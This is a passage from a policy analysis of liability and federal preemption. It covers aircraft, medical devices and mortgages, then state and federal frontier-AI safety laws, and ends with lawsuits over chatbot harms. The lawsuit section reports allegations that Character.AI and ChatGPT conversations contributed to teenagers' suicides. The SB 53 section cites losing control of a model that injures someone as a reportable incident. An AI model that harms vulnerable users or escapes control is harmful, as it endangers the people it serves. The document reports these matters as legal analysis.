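Rogers concludes that safety did not systematically change for these devices, but his preferred comparison shows about three more hospitalizations a year per device type, from a starting point of 0.25. The other two comparisons give nearly the same number but are too imprecise to rule out no change. Wider use of the devices could explain some of the increase. But with only 12 device types, the lack of a clear effect on deaths and life-threatening events is weak evidence of safety.

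Older kinds of device did better after moving to a lower class, probably because engineers had already learned how they fail. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once that kind of device has existed for about 30 years, and that moving one from Class II to Class I does so after 63 years. These thresholds are rough, but they suggest that removing a safeguard is riskiest while a technology is new.

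### Small aircraft and the 1994 act

The strongest evidence that ending liability can reduce harm comes from small aircraft. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. By then, Cessna had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. Planes stay in use for decades, so a company could face a lawsuit over one it had built in the 1940s.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most injury suits against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. It overrode state law and created no federal compensation to replace the lost claims, so Congress deliberately left most people hurt in older planes without a remedy against the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, kept all its powers.

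Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, recognized that the 18-year limit on suing aircraft manufacturers created an unusually clean experiment. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accident rates change when the right to sue ends, the cause is probably the behavior of owners and pilots.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose an accident would cost a plane's owner $1 million, and an extra inspection each year lowers the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000. The inspection is worth $1,000 a year. If the owner expects to recover 40% of any loss from the manufacturer, he gains only $600 from the inspection and will skip it if it costs $800. Once he can no longer sue, he bears the whole loss and has a reason to pay for the inspection.

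Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 planes from the federal registry and followed them from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the act. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% for the older planes, from roughly 7.4 accidents per 1,000 planes to 6.6. The decline was 13.6% in the published version of the study, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

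Further checks supported the result. Planes that turned 18 after the act passed also had about 11% fewer accidents from that age on. When Helland and Tabarrok tested the act as if Congress had passed it in 1987, they found no drop in accidents, so reaching a certain age does not seem to explain the effect.

As the theory predicts, owners and pilots also retired more of their old planes and flew the rest much less at night. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since the planes in those accidents should be closer to a random sample. After the act, the crews of older planes were more likely to be wearing seat belts and to have filed a flight plan, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected within the past year.

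Pilots' associations also lobbied hard for the act, even though pilots lost rights to sue under it, because they worried that manufacturers were leaving the business. People rarely campaign to give up a right to sue, so this is good evidence that the old system did many pilots more harm than good. Cessna went back to making small planes soon after the act passed.

Liability may even have made flying more dangerous before 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that these costs cut sales of new planes by 90% and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They say the costs also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. Their claim that liability caused the whole fall in sales is weak, because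 high interest rates and a deep recession in the early 1980s also discouraged people from buying planes.

The main weakness of Helland and Tabarrok's study is that it measures accidents per plane rather than per hour flown. Some of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss to those who enjoyed flying. Their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year also assumes that fatal accidents fell as fast as other accidents. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents clearly declined, although Tabarrok reports in a post that the published version also found fewer major accidents among those not involving mechanical failure.

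The study can't show whether manufacturers designed new planes less carefully after 1994, but the act gave them little reason to. They are still liable for accidents in a plane's first 18 years. The act removed liability for later accidents, which mattered least when they were designing a plane because any damages were so far off. At 5% interest, a dollar of damages due in 20 years costs 38 cents today.

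### Mortgages after the 2004 preemption order

States began passing laws against predatory lending in 1999. DiMaggio and Kermani describe how these laws restricted mortgages to riskier borrowers, for example by requiring lenders to verify that a borrower could repay and by limiting fees and penalties for early repayment. By early 2004, Georgia and more than 30 other states had passed such laws, according to Whalen's *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (2004).

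That year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, ruled that these laws did not apply to those banks. The OCC still barred them from making a loan based mainly on what they would recover by foreclosing, without regard to whether the borrower could repay, but this rule was much less detailed than many of the state laws it displaced.

The order freed national banks from the state laws but left many other lenders bound by them, and it changed little in states that had no such laws. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) used both contrasts to separate the effect of the order from the wider lending boom. It found that the order directly increased risky lending and foreclosures, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. Quercia told the magazine that state laws had worked,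 but that lenders given a "regulatory free pass" would take advantage of it. The team later published its analysis as *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012).

The market data fit this finding. *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, a paper from an advocacy group, reports that in states where national banks had been subject to stricter laws, their share of lending to people with poor credit rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007. National banks in these states also made more loans with complicated terms, such as penalties for early repayment.

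Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York, called the federal government "a willing accomplice to the lenders". *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) quotes him to dispute the idea that preemption caused the financial crisis. Market shares give its argument some support, since other lenders still made about 80% of these loans in 2007 even in the states where national banks expanded most. Preemption could have made the crisis worse without being its main cause.

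The main weakness of the mortgage study is that national banks may have had other reasons to take more risk at the time, such as growing demand from investors who bought the loans. Some national banks may also have loosened their standards before the change, because the OCC had already concluded in 2003 that Georgia's law did not bind them. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

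Congress closed much of this gap after the crash. In 2010 it made state consumer laws harder for the OCC to override and required all lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The detailed federal rule took effect in January 2014, ten years after the OCC's order.

### Who controls the risk

The studies disagree much less once one asks who could have prevented the harm and what protection was left after the change:

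| What changed | Who could still reduce the risk | What protection remained | Measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of small planes lost liability after 18 years | Owners and pilots | Federal aviation rules, liability for newer planes | Accidents fell by 11% to 14% |
| Makers of approved devices lost most liability | Makers, and doctors to some extent | FDA review | Not measured |
| Class II devices lost FDA clearance | Makers | Lawsuits, probably stronger than before | Hospitalizations rose less than for similar devices |
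| Class III devices moved to clearance | Makers | Clearance, few lawsuits | Hospitalizations probably rose |
| National banks escaped state lending laws | Lenders | A less detailed federal rule | Risky lending and foreclosures rose |

Ending liability reduced accidents where potential victims had most of the remaining control over the risk. A pilot can have an old plane inspected or decide not to fly at night, but a patient can do almost nothing to stop a wire in his heart from cracking. Helland and Tabarrok also doubt that consumers elsewhere would necessarily respond as they did in aviation, which is heavily regulated and where people get a lot of safety information.

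The 1994 act makes this distinction. People on the ground who are hit by a plane and patients on emergency medical flights kept the right to sue, and neither group controls how carefully the plane is maintained. The act also preserved suits against manufacturers that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about a danger.

Borrowers had more control than patients, since they could refuse a bad loan. But lenders wrote the terms and knew far more about how such loans usually turned out. Many lenders also sold their loans to investors, so the order removed a legal restraint from companies that would bear little of the loss.

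A company's control over the danger also matters in deciding who should be liable. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont's liability was out of proportion to what it could earn from such sales. Galasso and Luo, summarizing their earlier work, report that large suppliers then withdrew from the market and that innovation in several kinds of implant fell sharply. In 1998, Congress limited the liability of such suppliers but left implant makers open to lawsuits. That is a better model for preemption than immunity for everyone involved, because it protects companies with little control over the danger while keeping pressure on those with a lot.

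### What the studies could not measure

None of these studies covers null preemption. Aircraft, devices and national banks all had a federal regulator before and after the change, so the results probably understate the effect of removing lawsuits and state rules when no agency regulates the industry.

These studies also leave out most of what injured people lose. If accidents fall by 11%, the other 89% still happen, and people hurt in an old plane usually can't recover anything from its maker. The studies also don't put a value on the company documents that lawsuits reveal, or count illnesses that appear decades after someone used a product.

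The most serious omission is rare catastrophes. If removing a rule doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, the chance of seeing no disaster over ten years falls only from 90% to 82%. A researcher would most likely record zero disasters either way and find no effect. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, removing the rule adds $1 billion a year in expected losses.

A difference-in-differences study may miss a disaster even if it happens, because the method subtracts whatever happens to both groups. The crash of 2008 hurt borrowers of every kind of lender, in states with and without lending laws. If risky loans by national banks helped bring down house prices across the country, the study would subtract the resulting defaults at other lenders, and its estimate would leave out the largest harm that preemption had done.

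## What would replace state AI safety laws

Congress may next displace state AI laws that address rare catastrophes, the kind of harm that statistical studies are most likely to miss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to plan for disasters that have not happened, so nobody can yet measure whether the laws prevent them. For now, the best way to judge a proposed federal replacement is to compare its text with the text of the state laws.

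### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose AI model, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helped someone design a biological weapon.

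According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law's core requirement is that large developers publish a plan for finding and reducing these risks. Each developer must explain who in the company is responsible, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it would respond to an incident. It must then follow its plan.

A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model that then injures someone. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

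New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, register with a new state office and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labor law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

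The California and New York laws require fairly little. State officials don't approve safety plans or models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Several leading companies had published safety plans voluntarily before California's SB 53. The law mainly made it possible to punish a company for ignoring its plan, though a $1 million fine is less than two hours' sales for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

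SB 53 also avoids duplication by allowing California's emergency office to accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's. The state rule therefore gives way only after an equivalent federal one exists, much as state boat-safety rules did in the 1970s.

### What the federal government does now

No federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks or publish a safety plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

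*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026, a day before OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release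 information about the testing framework.

The federal government has shown that it can stop a model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state do. But companies have no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is applying one consistently. Export controls also don't require a company to publish a plan or report an incident, so those duties would end if the state laws were preempted.

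### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws or regulations that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It would have imposed no federal safety duties on developers to replace the state rules.

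The Senate rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Two Republican senators agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, but the deal soon collapsed, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision from the budget bill. Under the House text, California could have passed SB 53, which was still a bill then, but could not have enforced it until 2035.

This was the purest case of null preemption among the AI proposals. House Republican leaders considered trying again that November by attaching preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez), but Congress passed the bill without it.

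### What the administration tried without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

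An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. One likely argument is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Before Trump signed the order, Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies objected that the Justice Department would be "using litigation to create" a standard rather than enforcing one Congress had passed, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

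The order has probably done more through threats than through court rulings. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on the federal challenge to it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat of losing broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the laws it considered onerous. A state that drops a bill for this reason ends up with no rule, as it would under a moratorium, but Congress has not voted for that result.

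Many other states went ahead with AI bills despite the order. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months after the order, state lawmakers were passing narrower bills on subjects such as chatbots for children, AI in employment and catastrophic risk.

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability, among others, and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The recommendations changed no law, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains. If Congress followed them, existing agencies would have to enforce whatever federal rules replaced the state laws. If Congress preempted the state laws first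 and left the standard for later, there would be no rules on frontier safety in the meantime. Limits on liability could also leave people whom AI injures without a remedy.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

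The FTC has power over deceptive business practices, so its position is stronger than the FCC's was in *Mozilla*. But the FTC would still have to identify a real conflict between state and federal law. A state law that forced a company to deceive its customers might create one, but a requirement to publish a safety plan does not. Even if courts accepted the FTC's reasoning, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably survive.

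### The June draft

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill proposed in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have barred state laws on AI model development for three years and given developers federal duties. It would have required large frontier developers to address risks before releasing new models and to report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

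The draft also protected whistleblowers and relied on private auditors to check developers. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called this arguably stronger than the state laws but noted that no federal agency could block a release.

The draft's preemption clause could have displaced several state laws, including all three frontier safety laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The clause also covered subjects on which the draft set no binding rule. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says that federal officials would write voluntary standards for marking AI-generated images, audio and video. A company could then ignore the standards without breaking any law.

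The draft quickly drew opposition. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft turned the state floor into a federal ceiling. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, also opposed the draft as written, but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

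### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. It defines a large developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

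These thresholds would cover companies that spend heavily on research but sell little, which SB 53's revenue test can miss. They would also release some companies from state duties. A company that trains a frontier model but spends $900 million over three years would not be subject to the main federal duties, however high its revenue.

For the largest companies, the bill is stricter than the state laws in most respects:

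| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, subject to federal minimum standards |
| Outside review | Not required | Not required | Annual audit for large developers, plus continuing assessment for very large ones |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
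| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to suspend a model | No | No | Yes |

Under the bill's daily penalty, a company that ignored one duty for a month could owe $30 million, instead of $1 million under SB 53. The bill also makes a developer report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

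The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own plan. A very large developer would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That is a loose test. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk and cut the expected damage by $5 billion. An assessor could still recommend the safeguard. The company would have to explain its response, and the assessor would comment on it, but the bill doesn't expressly require the company to adopt the safeguard, though the regulations might.

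The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

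No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government acted on that ground in an episode like the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, it would have to provide written reasons and a hearing. It could still use export controls for other reasons.

State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue companies for federal penalties. This makes it less likely that the rules would go unenforced, because a state could act when federal officials would not. But a state could not sue a company over a violation while the US attorney general was suing it over the same violation. A weak federal case could therefore block state lawsuits, at least for a while.

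### Where the preemption goes further than the duties

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and rules for state governments' own use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes this as matching preemption to what the bill regulates, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of preemption.

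The preemption clause and the federal duties match more closely than in the June draft, but not exactly. The clause applies to any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the duties apply only to companies with frontier models. Suppose a biology company trains a small model that can design dangerous viruses, using a tenth of the computing power in the federal definition. The FRONTIER Act would not require the company to report an accident, and a state could not require a report either, which leaves a no-rule gap in an area where a small model might be very dangerous.

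Incident reporting has a similar problem. States could not make developers report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", however minor, except through a general law or one that protected children. The federal duty covers only critical incidents. If a model's safeguards against helping hackers failed for a week but no catastrophe resulted, the company might not have to tell any government.

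The federal thresholds could also become outdated. The Commerce Department would review them every two years but could only raise them. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about a ninth of the computing power, and the act would not cover the new model unless Congress passed another law. Raising the threshold makes sense if ordinary products start to cross it, but officials may also need to lower it.

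The timing is awkward too. The bill has no separate start date for preemption, so the clause would apply as soon as the president signed it, while most federal duties would begin later. If he signed on March 1, 2027, for example:

- State rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports would lose force that day.
- Federal officials would have until August 28 to create a channel for incident reports and write minimum standards for safety plans.
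- Large developers would not have to publish federal safety plans or hire auditors until March 1, 2028.

Companies would have to report on newly released models from the start, and most would probably leave their existing plans online. But for a year, no law specific to AI would require them to follow those plans. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

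The licensed assessments could start much later. A very large developer would have to begin them a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an organization with room to take it on as a client, and the bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first license. An administration that disliked the assessments could fail to license anyone, and states still could not require their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation reasonably worries that an independent market for this work does not exist yet, and argues that the government must do the work itself at first. The bill also gives the new office no money beyond fees that cover the cost of registering developers, whereas the June draft had funded CAISI.

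The whistleblower protections from the June draft are also gone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that employees could report a danger through the new federal channel and then lose their jobs. Workers in California would probably keep their protections under SB 53, because the preemption clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. Workers in Texas might have little protection.

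The clause might not displace SB 53. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". The sponsors' summary contradicts that reading, but the Supreme Court has often been reluctant to use supporters' statements to add what a bill's text lacks. Companies might still win, because the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Congress could settle the question by naming in the bill the state laws it would displace.

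The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. Some critics of the draft still welcomed the Act's changes. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing group AVERI, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Permanent preemption is probably acceptable for regulating companies with frontier models if their federal duties are permanent too, but it is much harder to defend for developers that the bill does not regulate.

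### The Senate draft and Trahan's federal floor

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that went further than the House bill. It would place a legal duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws.

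Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, who wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. They had not published any bill text. A duty of care could be much stronger than the state disclosure laws it replaced, or it could be a vague promise that nobody enforced. That would depend on who tests the models, which laws the bill overrides, and whether injured people could sue under the new duty.

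On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published a new plan that would make the federal rules a floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would preserve state laws more protective than the federal bill and preempt weaker ones. A state could then regulate the biology company with the small model, and California could keep its whistleblower protections without a dispute over what the clause covers.

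A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline is plainly weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours. But a state law that required reports within 24 hours, and only for incidents that injured someone, would be harder to compare because it would be faster but narrower. Congress could avoid most such disputes by letting states add duties as long as companies can also obey the federal ones.

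The eight federal proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | State duties that would fall | Federal duty in their place | Who would enforce it | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all rules specific to AI | None | Nobody | No rule |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Those that courts strike down or states abandon under pressure | None | Justice and Commerce departments act against states, not developers | No rule |
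| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules that Congress considers too burdensome, and some liability | A national standard not yet written | Existing agencies | No rule until Congress writes one, and possibly no remedy |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Rules that conflict with the FTC's view of deception, probably not safety plans | The existing ban on deceptive practices | FTC | No rule on whatever else the state law covered |
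| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | CAISI, with private auditors | No rule where federal standards are voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting by developers | Similar duties, mostly stricter, for frontier developers | Commerce Department, US and state attorneys general | No rule for smaller developers or during the first year, and possibly outdated or unchecked rules later |
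| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unknown | Duty of care, and government power to block models | Not settled | Unknown without a text |
| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Only weaker rules | Federal minimum duties | Probably as in the FRONTIER Act | Unchecked rules if neither level enforces them |

### The case for one national standard

President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Obernolte and Trahan make the argument more carefully in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They call many of the state efforts serious work, but point out that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines."

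Supporters of preemption are right that frontier safety is a national problem. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, and someone in Ohio could use it to plan an attack that kills people in Florida. Voters outside California should also have a say in how the company prevents such attacks.

The cost of complying with several state laws is a weaker argument for preemption, at least so far. If three state laws each cost a very large developer $5 million a year, the developer would spend $45 million over three years, less than half a percent of the $10 billion or more it spends on AI in that time. The California and New York laws also require similar plans. Costs could rise sharply if many states required separate audits with different methods, and this would affect smaller developers first.

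Federal expertise is a better reason for preemption. Government scientists can use classified information about biological and nuclear weapons to test whether a model would help someone build one, and a state attorney general usually can't. Spreading detailed reports about a model's weaknesses across dozens of state offices would also give hackers more places to steal them from. These are reasons for the federal government to test models and protect sensitive reports, but they don't justify letting a company abandon its published safety plan before a federal duty replaces it.

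OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws, Khan writes. A year earlier, in 2025, Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. OpenAI's proposal fits Hills's theory that state laws push companies to seek federal ones. The model withdrawals in June probably also made companies more interested in a federal statute, because they showed what federal control without one might look like.

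Critics worry most about what happens after Congress acts. J.B. Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen complained that the June draft deferred to federal testing and oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist" (quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the draft, published surveys in which 56% of people in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI protections. The word "weaken" encourages people to answer no, so the surveys are little evidence of what voters would think of a strict federal replacement.

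The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this criticism by putting duties and penalties in the statute itself. For the largest developers, it would probably protect the public better than SB 53 does, if the Commerce Department were willing to enforce it. Congress could close the Act's worst gaps by limiting preemption to developers with federal duties and keeping state rules in force until those duties begin. Companies with frontier models would still get one national standard.

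### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan's office says she will pursue both. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

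President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for lighter regulation that both sides could accept. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill Congress must pass every year, or wait for a crisis to change the politics. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate".

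Companies and the White House want relief from state laws, but a federal floor would give them little. Democrats have less reason to agree to a ceiling once they control the committees. A compromise might bar states from going beyond federal law on the specific duties it imposes and leave them free to act everywhere else. That would be close to the FRONTIER Act with a narrower preemption clause.

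A moratorium with no replacement rules now looks very unlikely to pass. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress begins.

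## Lawsuits over harm from AI models

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives people injured by an AI model a right to sue, so they have to rely on general state law, most of which predates computers. That law already applies to harms that the frontier safety laws don't address, such as a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide. Congress could unintentionally displace it with a poorly worded preemption clause.

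### What plaintiffs claim

Most plaintiffs bring several claims at once, because each needs different proof:

- Negligence: the company did not take reasonable care, for example in testing a model before release.
- Defective design: the product was unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, the maker must pay even if it was careful.
- Failure to warn: the company knew or should have known about a danger and did not tell users.
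- Unfair or deceptive business practices: the company misled customers, or broke another law in the course of business. State attorneys general can bring these claims too.

The difference between negligence and strict liability could decide many AI cases. Suppose a company spends a year testing a chatbot with the best methods available and still misses a dangerous flaw. Someone harmed by that flaw would probably lose a negligence claim but might win a strict liability claim. Strict liability generally applies only to products, though, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one.

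### Is a chatbot a product?

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed, including the claims over design and missing warnings. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment.

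Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) says in its title that she settled the product question, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes it as still open. The second reading is safer, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim.

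The ruling also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, considered this especially notable. Garcia alleged that Google gave the service significant help while knowing about its dangers. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided the merits, so the ruling never went to an appeals court.

California judges have been less willing to extend product law. In the state's coordinated lawsuits over social media, a judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a jury in one of those cases found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Plaintiffs can therefore win without strict liability, but they must prove the company was careless, which usually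 requires internal documents.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, brings design and warning claims, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents allege that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, since it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

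A San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI in February 2026, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would defeat the strict liability claims. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. Schulman's ruling on this question could affect every family at once.

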